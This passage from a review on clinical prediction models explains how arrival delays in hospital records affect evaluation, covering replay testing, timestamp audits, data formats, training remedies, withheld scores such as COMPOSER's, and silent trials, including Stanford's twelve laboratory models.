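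Neither study tested such notes. EarlyDx writes "None" in any section without data, whether the results are pending or nobody ordered the test. Chen and colleagues withheld the doctors' plans. At a typical checkpoint before the last, five items in the record were not yet available, and the systems had no list of these items. Some of the faults that physicians found, such as settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0% of all faults), might be less common if the input showed that a relevant result was pending.

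Information about pending tests has improved risk scores little so far. Guo and colleagues raised AUROC by 0.007 by using separate events for order, collection and result, and adding the names and times of pending items gave a similarly small gain in *MILM*. But a language model also recommends actions, and a pending result may change the right action even when it barely changes the risk. For example, it can make a second order unnecessary or be a reason to delay discharge.

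The model also has to revise its plan when the result arrives. Chen and colleagues tested something similar by correcting the AI systems after their first mistake. Corrections that explained the problem resolved 73.6% of the mistakes by the next checkpoint, compared with 24.8% for a bare instruction to reconsider. But within two checkpoints, a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following the advice after newer results had made it outdated. Similarly, a model that reads "pending" at 03:00 could still be following a plan based on that status at 03:05, after the result has arrived.

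A direct experiment would need few resources. Researchers could give a model the same case at the same hour in three versions, with the lactate marked as pending, marked as not ordered, or left out. They could then give the model the lactate result and record whether its recommendations change when they should.

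## How can stored records be replayed in the order in which they arrived?

Replay evaluation tests a model on stored records, giving it only the data that had arrived by each prediction time. Researchers can run it before a hospital has built a live feed, and it puts no patient at risk. Its results depend on the accuracy of the recorded arrival times, so much of the work is checking timestamps.

### The procedure

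1. **List every input** with its source, event time and availability time, and note whether the availability time comes from the record or from an assumption.
2. **Set the prediction times** by a rule that a live system could follow, such as every hour from admission.
3. **Rebuild each patient's record** as it stood at each of those times.
4. **Simulate unknown delays** by drawing them from delays that someone has measured.
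5. **Withhold whole sources**, for example all radiology reports, and run the test again.
6. **Report accuracy, calibration and the number of alerts** by hours since admission and by the share of inputs present.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that the list of inputs include separate times for when a sample was collected, when the result was produced and when it became available to clinicians. It also recommends noting whether each measurement came from routine monitoring, a care protocol or a clinician's suspicion. Even with orders removed, the inputs can still reflect suspicion, because a worried nurse may also take vital signs more often.

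Rebuilding the record is hardest for data without dates. *ClinSeekAgent* reports that two existing tests of AI systems kept undated tables in full. *ClinSeekAgent* keeps only the rows linked to something already visible, such as an order, and hides discharge and death fields until discharge. The older tests also selected discharge summaries by charted time. One question asked for a patient's diagnosis at 17:47, and the system could read a summary that named the answer, a flare of Crohn's disease (an inflammation of the bowel).

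Albu and colleagues suggest a check for the code that prepares the inputs. Researchers run the code on a whole stay at once, then run it again in steps, giving it only the data up to each prediction time. Both runs should produce the same inputs for a given prediction time, such as 03:00. If the inputs differ, the code is using later data. The check cannot detect a wrong timestamp, since both runs would rely on it.

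Where the record lacks an availability time, researchers can simulate one:

t_available = t_event + D

Here D is a delay drawn at random from measured delays for the same kind of item. If a replay instead gave every radiology report the median delay, it would show all of them as available once that delay had passed, when half were still pending. Results from one blood sample often arrive together, so they should share the same value of D. Researchers should also repeat the simulation several times to see how much the findings vary between runs.

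The measured delays should come from a similar ward, because emergency and intensive care patients wait different lengths of time for their reports. Even then, drawing delays at random ignores any link between delay and how sick a patient is. If a laboratory rushes the samples of the sickest patients, the simulation will release their results too late.

Breaking down the results by record completeness matters because records vary so much at the same point in care. In Li and colleagues' emergency data, 74% of patients had an electrocardiogram reading by admission, 65% had a radiology report and 34% had a heart ultrasound. However, groups with more and less complete records contain different patients, so isolating the effect of a missing source requires withholding it from patients who have it.

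### Why prediction times must not depend on the outcome

Researchers sometimes choose a prediction time by counting back from the outcome, for example to six hours before sepsis begins. A live system cannot do this, because nobody knows whether or when sepsis will begin. Counting back also makes the outcome look far more common than it is at a typical hour.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, each 24 hours after admission, and the other 950 stay for 48 hours without developing it. A model that predicts whether sepsis will develop within the next six hours flags 60% of the cases where sepsis follows and 4% of the others.

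| | One prediction per patient, counted back from onset | A prediction every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions followed by sepsis within six hours | 50 | 300 |
| Other predictions | 950 | 46,500 |
| Correct alerts | 30 | 180 |
| False alerts | 38 | 1,860 |
| Positive predictive value | 44% | 9% |

The model separates the two kinds of prediction equally well in both columns. The second column shows what staff would experience, though a hospital could reduce the number of alerts by muting repeats.

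Counting back can also distort the training data. Researchers in New York compared two ways of building a model that predicts death within a year of a hospital admission, treating a discharge to hospice care as a death. In the first, they started from each patient's death, or last visit if no death was recorded, and kept the one admission closest to a year earlier. In the second, they counted forward from each admission. They then applied both models to admissions from 2017, a year they had not used to build either model.

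| | Counting back from the outcome | Going forward from admission |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions for building and testing | 23,579 | 92,148 |
| AUROC in cross-validation | 0.899 | 0.904 |
| AUROC on 2017 admissions | 0.832 | 0.883 |
| AUPRC on 2017 admissions | 0.416 | 0.565 |

The two models had almost the same AUROC in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the development data and tests on the rest. The difference between them appeared only in the 2017 admissions. Alert thresholds from the first design were also unreliable, because a threshold that gave a certain positive predictive value on the test data could give a much higher or lower one in 2017.

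Counting back had discarded about three quarters of the admissions, including many of the awkward ones, such as repeat stays by the same patient. It also skewed the dates, because deaths were spread fairly evenly over the four years while survivors' last visits clustered near the end. But the second model also had nearly four times as much data, which probably explains some of its advantage.

The 2017 test covered 17,868 of that year's 29,382 admissions, because the researchers excluded patients who were not known to have died and could not be followed for a year. Deaths were therefore more common in the test than among all the patients a live model would have scored.

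The same rule applies to choosing patients. Albu and colleagues warn against defining a group of heart patients by their discharge codes, or by a stay on the cardiology ward that began days after admission. Researchers can use the reason for admission instead, or start the predictions when the patient reaches the cardiology ward. They should never exclude a patient because of a later death.

### Auditing the timestamps

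A simple audit is to count how many timestamps fall exactly on the hour. If staff recorded true times to the minute, about one in 60 would. A much larger share suggests that the software filed entries under a scheduled time, as it did with the nursing task that the nurse entered at 11:31 but the software stored at 08:00. Albu and colleagues add that a timestamp exactly on the hour may belong to a task that staff planned but never carried out.

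If an entry's real entry time is lost, Albu and colleagues recommend moving it to the end of the relevant period, such as the nurse's shift. If the shift ends at 16:00, the replay would hide an entry made at 11:31 for about four and a half hours too long. This prevents leakage but makes the test pessimistic, and a model trained this way would learn not to rely on data it would have in use. For items with only a date, they suggest either the end of the day or a typical time of entry, such as noon for medication orders if staff place nearly all of them in the morning.

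Their guide contains several other checks:

| What to check | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Times against admission and discharge | Many entries outside the stay | Shifted dates |
| Order of events in a random sample of stays | Intensive care data before the patient got there | Errors in extraction |
| Most important inputs in a trial model | A history of blood infection is the best predictor of a new one | The current stay has leaked into the history |
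| Share of missing values | No gaps where some are normal | The extraction software filled them |

A few entries outside the stay are normal, since some laboratory results come back after the patient has gone home.

Automated checks can miss many faults unless they compare the converted data with the source. Yang and colleagues planted 28 faults in their converted data, and their full set of 55 checks found them all. When they left out the 21 checks that compare the output with source files, settings and reference tables, the remaining 34 found only 13 of the faults. A standard quality tool for hospital data found five of the nine faults it could have detected. The team chose the faults itself, so the perfect score does not predict how many unknown faults the checks would catch.

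Sometimes an audit shows that the arrival times can't be established. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, tried to predict how doctors in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, would fill in a daily questionnaire about infection and organ failure. Each form covers the 24 hours up to 14:00. All 585,791 entries carry the time 14:00, and nothing shows when a doctor wrote them.

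The model used the previous day's answers and 24 hours of measurements. With measurements up to 08:00 on the day of the new form, it beat a simple rule that mostly copied the old answers by 0.0019 in average F1. But those measurements covered 18 of the 24 hours that the new form describes. When Fracarolli and Riezler stopped the measurements at 14:00 the day before, the advantage shrank to 0.0001, which was indistinguishable from zero.

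This does not prove leakage, because the earlier cut-off also removes the newest and probably most useful measurements. If doctors filled in the form in the afternoon, a model that ran at 08:00 could fairly use everything up to then. But without entry times, the researchers could not tell when the model could have made its prediction.

### What the common data formats keep

Hospitals often convert their records into a shared format so that researchers can reuse code across hospitals. OMOP, named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, sorts data into tables with standard codes. MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard, stores one row per event and is meant for machine learning.

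Yang and colleagues compared published OMOP and MEDS versions of the 100-patient MIMIC-IV sample with their own. Neither published version had a separate availability time. The laboratory table in MIMIC has a storetime column, but the conversions dropped it.

The MEDS format requires columns for the patient, the time and a code for what happened. It defines the time as when the measurement occurred, and lets a model use all events that occur at or before the prediction time. Software that follows these definitions filters events only by when they occurred. Developers may add columns, so they could also store when each record became available and filter on both times.

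The official MEDS tutorial guards against some leaks by leaving out the length of an intensive care stay and placing procedures that have only a date at the end of that day. For bedside measurements, though, it keeps charttime and drops storetime, while noting that this choice needs further investigation. Its two printed sample rows have a charttime of midnight, but staff had stored them at 23:45 and 23:43 the evening before. For these rows, even the event condition is wrong, because it would hide values that a live model could already read.

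OMOP has one main time for each measurement, and hospitals do not agree on what it means:

| Version of OMOP | Time stored with a laboratory result | What happens to the other time |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | The one closest to the blood draw | No column for it |
| British critical care | When the result became visible to clinicians | The sample time goes in a separate table |
| Draft international conversion guide | When the measurement applies to the patient | The conversion drops the release time |

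The Stanford rule comes from the page *measurement* in the university's data dictionary. The British one comes from *Alchemist / Critical Care*, the documentation of a format for sharing intensive care data. With this format, researchers can also often tell a pending test from one that nobody ordered, because a test without a result may have a row in the table of samples but has none in the table of measurements.

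A replay written for the British data would run on Stanford's without an error message, but it would leak results early, because the same column would make each result visible from about the time of the blood draw.

*FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a draft guide from the standards organisation HL7, describes how to convert FHIR data into OMOP, a format for research data. Hospital systems generally use the FHIR standard to send a patient's data to a prediction model. A FHIR message can include both the time to which a result applies and the time of its release. The draft copies the first, and its developers have disabled the line that would copy the second. A live model may therefore receive the release time when the research data lacks it. The draft changes often, so HL7 could still fix this.

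Better formats cannot restore arrival times that the source never supplied. Yang and colleagues had to assume these times for nearly all timed events in the Colorado data, so a replay of those data would depend almost entirely on simulated delays, which researchers would have to base on measurements made elsewhere.

### What a replay cannot recover

An entry with a correct timestamp may have been changed since that time. In one of the MIMIC-IV histories that Yang and colleagues print, a record for a laxative dates from hour 12 of a 75-hour stay, so their rule makes it available to a model at hour 44. But the record's status is "Discontinued via patient discharge", which presumably replaced an earlier status when the patient left. A model given this status at hour 44 therefore has information about a discharge that has not happened yet. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does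 not track revisions or the availability of individual fields.

Researchers can drop fields that staff or software are likely to update, such as statuses and end times. But they cannot restore the earlier values, and a mistake that staff corrected before the extraction leaves no trace.

Replaying records also means assuming that the live system works. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* describes a model that was supposed to score patients within minutes of admission. Over nine months, the system detected 49,785 admissions, collected data for 48,797 and made 41,728 predictions. About 16% of detected admissions had no prediction, though not necessarily because of faults. Database downtime delayed some predictions, and just under 8% came more than six hours after admission.

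That model flagged 104 patients as high-risk, including 11 whom the hospital's system had wrongly labelled as inpatients. If staff later corrected the labels, a replay would leave those patients out and miss the false alarms.

Researchers can imitate outages by withholding a data source from every patient at once for several hours, but they have to guess how often outages will happen. They cannot imitate how clinicians would respond to the model's alerts, because the stored record shows only what clinicians did without them. For example, an alert at 03:00 might lead a doctor to order a lactate test at 03:10, which would change the model's input at 04:00.

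### Snapshots and audit logs

A hospital can preserve information about when data arrived, which its completed records lose, in three ways. First, it can copy the relevant database tables at regular intervals. If the invented patient's lactate is absent from the 03:00 copy and present in the 04:00 copy, it arrived in between, and a cautious replay would make it available from 04:00. Second, the hospital can use an audit log, which records who viewed or changed an entry and when, and which could give the arrival time as 03:05. Third, it can save the exact inputs the model receives each time it runs, as the Michigan team did before tracing its model's errors to particular inputs.

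| Method | What it recovers | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database snapshots | Earlier values of everything in the copied tables | Changes that come and go between copies | Storage, and load on the database |
| Audit logs | The time of each logged change | Old values, if the log notes only that someone made a change | Work to interpret the logs, and staff privacy |
| Saved model inputs | Exactly what the live model received | Data that the model did not use | A working live feed |

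Hourly snapshots produce 8,760 copies a year. Storing only the rows that have changed saves most of the space, but researchers must then reassemble the record for each prediction time. Daily snapshots take less space and may be enough for a model that runs once a day, if the hospital takes them just before the model runs, but they would be nearly useless for a sepsis model that runs every hour.

Audit logs may already cover past years, because hospitals keep them for security. Snapshots and saved inputs are available only from the date someone sets up their collection, so a hospital that wants to replay next year's admissions with them has to start collecting before those patients arrive.

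Researchers could test the replay with as little as a month of inputs saved from the live system. They could rebuild the record for the same patients and prediction times, then count how many values match the saved inputs. Values that appear only in the replay suggest leakage or a failing feed, while those that appear only in the live data suggest that the replay's delays are too long.

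## Which choices in training and system design reduce the mismatch?

The code that rebuilds old records for a replay test can also build a training set. Training on those rebuilt records is the simplest remedy, because the model learns only from what was readable at the time. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, this approach recovered the accuracy lost by training on backdated diagnoses. The fault in that experiment was extreme, so most teams would gain less.

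The main drawback is the work of checking timestamps. Filtering also has the same limits as a replay test, such as missing arrival times and overwritten values.

### Choosing inputs that arrive early and stay the same

Developers can also avoid data that change after entry. Ötles and colleagues replaced medication orders with administration records and identified current inpatients from the hospital's census instead of from patient class codes, which staff can revise during a stay. They report no accuracy figure for either change.

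Software can replace some unstable inputs without losing information. For example, it can compute Michigan's abnormality flags immediately from the laboratory value and its normal range, instead of waiting for the flags to arrive late.

Inputs that seldom arrive in time are a harder choice. In London, forms that were about half complete made the richer model worse than the simpler one on live data. Suppose an input is present for a share *a* of live predictions. When present, it lowers the model's average squared error by *g*. When absent, the model's error is higher by *l* than that of a model built without the input. The input is worth keeping if

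a × g > (1 − a) × l

If a form is available half the time, including it helps on average only if the gain when it is present exceeds the loss when it is absent. Training on records with some forms missing can reduce that loss, so developers should try that before they drop a useful input.

Every extra source also adds a connection that can fail. If a model needs ten sources and each works 99% of the time, all ten will work at once only about 90% of the time, assuming they fail independently.

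### Training on many moments of the same stay

A model that runs throughout a stay should be trained on time points from throughout a stay. The Michigan team picked three random days from each of 175,934 hospital stays, so that long stays would not dominate the training data. This is easy to do, but the days came from completed records, so training covered different stages of a stay but not delays in the data. Three random days would also be too few for a sepsis model that runs every hour, because they would include hardly any of the first hours after arrival. Developers of such a model should choose training times by the same rule that will determine when the model runs in use.

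### Hiding data on purpose

Modality dropout removes a whole data source from some training examples so that the model learns to predict without it. *ECG-R1* (2026) describes a system that interprets electrocardiograms from the recorded signal and an image. With the image missing, the system scored 36.8 out of 100 after ordinary training and 77.9 after training with dropout. With both sources available, it scored slightly lower with dropout training than without. The image probably shows the same heartbeats as the signal, so the model could compensate for its absence better than for that of a radiology report.

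Other methods may do better than dropout. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) compared several training methods when only 25% of the training cases had data from every source. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 0.38 for standard training, 0.44 for dropout and 0.46 for a system that generates a model to suit the available inputs.

*Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection* (2025) trains on every combination of sources at once and replaces a missing source with a learned marker instead of zeros. Training on every combination is practical with two sources, which have three combinations, but ten sources have 1,023.

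In these studies, the researchers chose which data to hide. *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring of Critical Care* (2026), for example, removes either the notes or the measurements, depending on which missing source the model is meant to handle. Hiding items at random creates different gaps from those caused by late data. If training hides 20% of items at random, the model sees the invented patient's lactate at 03:00 four times out of five, although no live feed could have delivered it by then. Her age and medical history, which are always available, are hidden one time in five.

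Hiding should therefore depend on how old an item is and how long such items usually take to arrive. If D is again a delay drawn from measured ones, then

P(item hidden | it is *h* hours old) = P(D > h)

Training that used the delays measured in the *MILM* study would hide the report on a scan from 3.2 hours ago about half the time, but would usually include a creatinine result from the same time. Drawing new delays on each pass through the data trains the model on the same patient with different results missing.

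If a dataset has reliable arrival times, developers can reproduce ordinary delays without simulation by training only on data that had arrived by the time of each prediction. They then need to hide additional inputs during training (dropout) only to prepare the model for failures that the records don't show, such as outages. Too much dropout can make the model rely too little on a useful source, and dropout doesn't protect against stale data.

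### Telling the model how old a value is

A model can treat old values more cautiously if it receives their age. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, does this by shrinking each value as it gets older. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, give a formula that simplifies to

weight = 2 / (1 + exp(α² × δ / 24))

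Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and the model learns a separate α for each input. A new value has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.88 after six hours and 0.54 after a day. The inputs are scaled so that zero is the average, so a very high lactate value moves toward the average as it ages.

The team chose this design so that the model could use the age of a value without learning that frequent testing means a sicker patient. But an average value is also what COMPOSER uses when a test has never been done, so the formula cannot distinguish a pending test from one that nobody ordered. That needs a separate input:

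| Time | Lactate value | Age of value | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | – | – | Not ordered |
| 03:00 | – | – | Pending for 50 minutes |
| 03:10 | The result | 1 hour | Available |

A model can use order and collection times only if the hospital sends them, and the measured gains from adding them have been small. The length of the wait may still help staff detect faults. If a lactate has been pending for six hours, the laboratory has probably lost the sample or the feed has failed.

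Another option is to train a separate model for each common pattern of inputs, such as one for patients with only vital signs and another for those who also have laboratory results. Each model is simple to test, but three optional sources produce eight patterns, and some will have few patients. A single network that receives the pattern as an input, like the one by Liang and colleagues, can share what it learns across patterns. Both approaches need patterns taken from records filtered by availability.

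### Learning from notes that the live model will not have

Some data sources may never be available in time for live predictions, but they can still help in training. In knowledge distillation, a "teacher" model uses all the data, and a "student" model learns to imitate the teacher's predictions using only the inputs available live. The hospital then runs only the student.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Training to Unimodal Deployment*, used this method to identify children who start talking late. Their data came from 3,466 children at Duke, half of them late talkers. They trained the teacher model on clinicians' notes and gave the student model only demographic details, diagnosis codes and procedure codes.

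The training has two parts. Distillation pulls the student's predicted probability for each child towards the teacher's and pushes its outputs for different children apart. Contrastive learning makes the numerical summary of a child's codes resemble the summary of the same child's note more than those of other children's notes. The team tested the parts separately and together on 694 children:

| Training | Data needed in use | AUROC (95% interval) |
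|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | Structured data | 0.656 (0.616–0.692) |
| With contrastive learning | Structured data | 0.687 (0.649–0.726) |
| With distillation | Structured data | 0.696 (0.656–0.733) |
| With both | Structured data | 0.705 (0.668–0.743) |
| Teacher | Notes as well | 0.985 (0.975–0.993) |

The student closed about 15% of the gap between the structured-data model and the teacher. The intervals overlap, but all the models were tested on the same children, so a paired comparison would have been more informative.

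It is not clear that the notes caused the whole gain. The predictions of a teacher with an AUROC of 0.985 are nearly the same as the true diagnoses, which the ordinary model was also trained on. Some of the gain may come from the different training objective, which the study did not test with the true diagnoses in place of the teacher's predictions. *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (2026) has a more careful design. To separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of training on incomplete data, it trains models with and without a teacher on data with identical gaps, and trains both again on data without gaps.

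The Duke study also tested a source that was permanently absent rather than late, and it used no arrival times. The late talkers' notes came from the visit where they were diagnosed, so the teacher model was recognising a condition that the clinician had probably just described. The study matched each late talker to another child by age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance, so the student model could gain little from those inputs. The AUROC could differ among ordinary patients.

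Distillation might suit hospitals that cannot obtain older scans in time. *Longitudinal Risk Prediction in Mammography with Privileged History Distillation* (2026) describes a model that uses a woman's earlier mammograms in training but needs only the current one in use. Distillation cannot supply a finding that exists only in the missing source. If the invented patient's X-ray shows pneumonia and her other data do not, the student model will miss it too.

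### A model built from single events

*A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces HealthPoint, a more complex attempt to handle incomplete records. It is designed to address together irregularly timed measurements, missing sources and patients whose outcomes are unknown. HealthPoint treats each measurement, note or image as a point defined by its content, time, modality and patient. The network uses all four properties to learn how much any two points should influence each other.

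The network compares points in stages, first within one source, then between a patient's sources, and then between patients. If a source is missing, the network estimates its representation from the patient's other data and from similar patients. It makes several predictions, some from a single source and some from combinations of sources, and reports the one with the highest confidence.

The main test predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of data in MIMIC-III. Of the training patients, 56% lacked one of the two sources, and the team deleted half the outcomes. HealthPoint had an AUROC of 0.921 and an AUPRC of 0.686, compared with best figures of 0.917 and 0.672 among 14 other models. The interval for its gain in AUROC over RedCore, a strong competitor, included zero on both datasets.

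HealthPoint also seemed to learn well from incomplete training data. When the share of training patients without a source rose to 90%, its AUPRC fell to 0.673, while RedCore's fell from 0.672 to 0.624. The test patients had the same gaps each time, with about 55% lacking a source, so the experiment varied only the gaps in training. A hospital with late data has the opposite problem, because its training records are complete and the gaps appear in use.

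The timestamps recorded when observations were made, not when the data arrived. In a second test, on MIMIC-IV, the model made its prediction at discharge, and Li, Zou and colleagues state that the result does not establish early-warning performance. Removing time as a property lowered the model's AUPRC on MIMIC-III from 0.686 to 0.664, so a test with real arrival times would be worthwhile.

Two features of the network could cause problems in live use. It compares patients within each batch, so a patient's score may depend on who else is in the batch. It also treats a predicted 3% risk of death as more confident than a predicted 40% risk, so a branch with little information could override one that has detected a real danger.

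### Withholding a score

When a record is missing too much data, a system can withhold its score. COMPOSER compares each new record with two stored sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If at most 5% of the examples in each set are as unusual as the new record, the system returns "indeterminate". The team chose the stored examples partly for their completeness, so very sparse records tend to get this result.

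In intensive care at Emory University Hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, about 85% fewer than the 0.296 produced by an ordinary neural network. The models also differ in other ways, including how they treat old values, so the effect of withholding predictions alone is unknown.

The figures are also hard to reconcile, because positive predictive value rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. An 85% drop in false alarms would have raised it to about 67% if the number of correct alarms had stayed the same. Either COMPOSER also lost most of the correct alarms, which its reported sensitivity contradicts, or Shashikumar and colleagues calculated the two measures in different ways.

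Results from live use are encouraging but inconclusive. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 sepsis patients at two San Diego emergency departments before and after COMPOSER's alerts began. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before the alerts and 9.5% afterwards, while a statistical model predicted 11.4% for the later period without them. More than half of the estimated 1.9-point reduction therefore comes from the predicted rise in mortality, not from the observed fall. The study was not randomised, and it did not compare COMPOSER with a version that always gives a score.

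Doctors may also react badly to a withheld prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions based on 45 real cases. An AI system estimated the chance of each of three causes. Some clinicians saw all its predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to mislead them. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong:

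| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference. Jabbour and colleagues also used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, which a hospital cannot do. Clinicians still saw the other predictions for the same patient, so the result may not apply to a system that withholds its only score.

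A message that gives the reason, such as "No score: lactate pending since 02:10", might work better. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes asking for more information from passing the case to a clinician. When data are late, the system can also wait, which is sensible if a result is due in five minutes but risky if it is due tomorrow.

The system could also give a range instead of withholding the score. Software could fill in several plausible values for a missing lactate result, run the model on each and report a risk of, for example, 4% to 25%. Developers should test such ranges separately on patients with many missing values and patients with few.

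### Who is left without a prediction

COMPOSER gave no score for 14–16% of the hours that emergency patients spent without sepsis and for 7–10% of the hours close to its onset. The lower rate near onset is reassuring, and only about 1% of sepsis patients went without a score for the whole period before onset in which an alarm would have counted as correct. But staff test patients more when they are worried, so the sepsis patients with the sparsest records are probably those whom nobody suspects yet, and who have the most to gain from a warning.

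Requiring particular laboratory results before giving a score could also affect some groups more than others. In the earlier data on results available within three hours, a system with this rule would give no score to 20.6% of Black patients and 15.1% of White patients. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), which presents a method for estimating ranges and withholding predictions, warns of such differences but does not measure them.

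Hospitals should count a withheld score as a missed alert when they calculate sensitivity. If a model catches 80% of the sepsis patients it scores but gives no score to 10% of sepsis patients, it catches 72% of all sepsis patients.

### Updating the score and falling back on a simpler one

A score should be updated when its inputs change. COMPOSER collects new data every hour, so a lactate result that arrives at 03:05 might not affect the score until 04:00. A system could instead recalculate the score whenever a key result arrives or staff correct one, though this would take more computing and might produce more alerts.

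Muting alerts can cancel the benefit. In San Diego, a nurse who answers an alert with "no infection suspected" mutes further alerts for that patient for eight hours. If the invented patient's nurse gave that answer at 03:00, a high lactate at 03:05 could not trigger another alert until 11:00. The hospital could lift the mute when an important pending result arrives.

Alerts should also show what the score is based on. COMPOSER's alert lists the inputs that raised the score most, and Boussina and colleagues monitor the median of every input to catch faults in the data feed. Adding each value's age and a list of pending results would let a nurse see that a low score at 03:00 was calculated without the pending lactate result. Whether this changes decisions is untested, and a long list could distract busy staff.

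When the main model cannot give a reliable score, a second method can take over. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how COMPOSER's developers later added a language model that considers 19 possible diagnoses when the sepsis score is in an uncertain range. A simpler fallback is a small model that uses only vital signs and age. This model needs its own alert threshold and calibration, and the screen should show which model produced the score.

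The fallback's inputs must also be available when it runs. At 03:00 the invented patient's vital signs are still on paper, so a model based on them would have no input data either. Her nurse could calculate a standard early-warning score by hand from the 02:00 readings, an hour before the software could run any model on them.

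## What must be tested on live data before clinical use, and who requires it?

A model trained on replayed records may still fail when it goes live, even if the hospital has planned for every late result, because the live feed may report a blood test in different units. A replay would miss this fault because it does not use the live feed. A silent trial, in which the model runs on the live feed but the clinicians treating the patients do not see its scores, would probably catch it. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on judging medical AI by its effect on patients, recommends silent trials because they show how a model behaves outside its training conditions without influencing care.

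### Running a silent trial

1. **Freeze the model**, the code that prepares its inputs and the alert threshold. If the team changes any of them halfway, the results before and after describe two different systems.
2. **Connect it to the feed it will use**, with the same trigger or schedule. A nightly copy of the database is no test for a model that will run every hour.
3. **Log every run**, including the failed ones, with each input as the model received it, the score and the time.
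4. **Extract the same patients later** from the research database, at least 30 days after the last discharge.
5. **Compare the inputs first**, then the scores, then the accuracy.
6. **Decide by criteria fixed beforehand.**

For the invented patient, the log would show that the sepsis model ran at 03:00 without a lactate value. The research database would contain one, but the normal delay would explain the difference, because the laboratory did not report the result until 03:05. If the value were still missing from the log at 04:00, the cause would be a fault in the feed.

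Comparing inputs comes first because it requires few patients and no outcome data. If the feed drops an important input for one patient in 20, a hospital with 500 admissions a week will see about 25 cases in the first week. Comparing accuracy takes longer, but a team with both versions of the data can separate the effect of the feed from the effect of a change in patients, as in Michigan.

The criteria might be that 99% of scheduled runs finish and that the lower end of the AUROC's confidence interval is above 0.75. The right numbers depend on what the model is for. A team that has spent two years on a model will be tempted to accept a lower bound of 0.74 if it sets the criteria after seeing the results.

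A silent trial can also reveal mistakes in how researchers selected patients for the earlier test on stored data. *DEPLOYR* points out that this test may have excluded patients based on information that isn't available at prediction time, so the live model has to score those patients too.

### How a rare outcome lengthens the trial

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, which is usually the patients with the outcome. If *n* patients have the outcome and many more do not, a standard approximation for the 95% margin of error around an AUROC of *A* is

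margin ≈ 1.96 × √[A² × (1 − A) / ((1 + A) × n)]

For an AUROC of 0.80, 100 patients with the outcome give a margin of about 0.05 either way, and 400 give about 0.026. A hospital with 500 admissions a week would have to wait this long:

| Share of patients with the outcome | Cases per week | Weeks to reach 100 cases | Weeks to reach 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| 5% | 25 | 4 | 16 |
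| 1% | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.7% | 3.5 | 29 | 114 |

The last row resembles the Michigan infection model, where the live data seemed to cause a loss of 0.016. After more than two years, the margin would still be wider than that loss. Comparing stored and live data for the same patients is more precise, because chance differences between groups of patients cancel out.

Deaths after surgery are somewhat more common. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Wingert and colleagues recorded 740 deaths in 41,722 operations over 32 months. Recording 100 deaths at that rate would take a little over four months.

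Even when the outcome is common, a very short trial is not enough. Many faults in a data feed appear at weekends or around software updates, and a two-week trial may supply 100 cases but includes only two weekends and probably no update.

### Twelve laboratory models at Stanford

DEPLOYR is software that lets Stanford researchers run their own models inside the hospital's record system. To try it out in 2023, the team silently ran 12 models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. Such models are meant to spare patients tests whose results are predictable. Each model ran whenever a clinician signed an order for the test it predicts.

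The team had trained the models on orders from 2015 to 2021, taken from a research warehouse. The live data came directly from the record system, and the trial lasted five weeks. All 12 models did worse on live data:

| Result to predict | Stored AUROC | Live AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
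| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Urea nitrogen | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Haematocrit | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

AUROC fell by just under 0.05 on average. Abnormal results are common, so five weeks were enough to estimate each live AUROC to within about 0.02. The estimates from stored data are less precise, and for some of the smaller drops the stored and live confidence intervals overlap.

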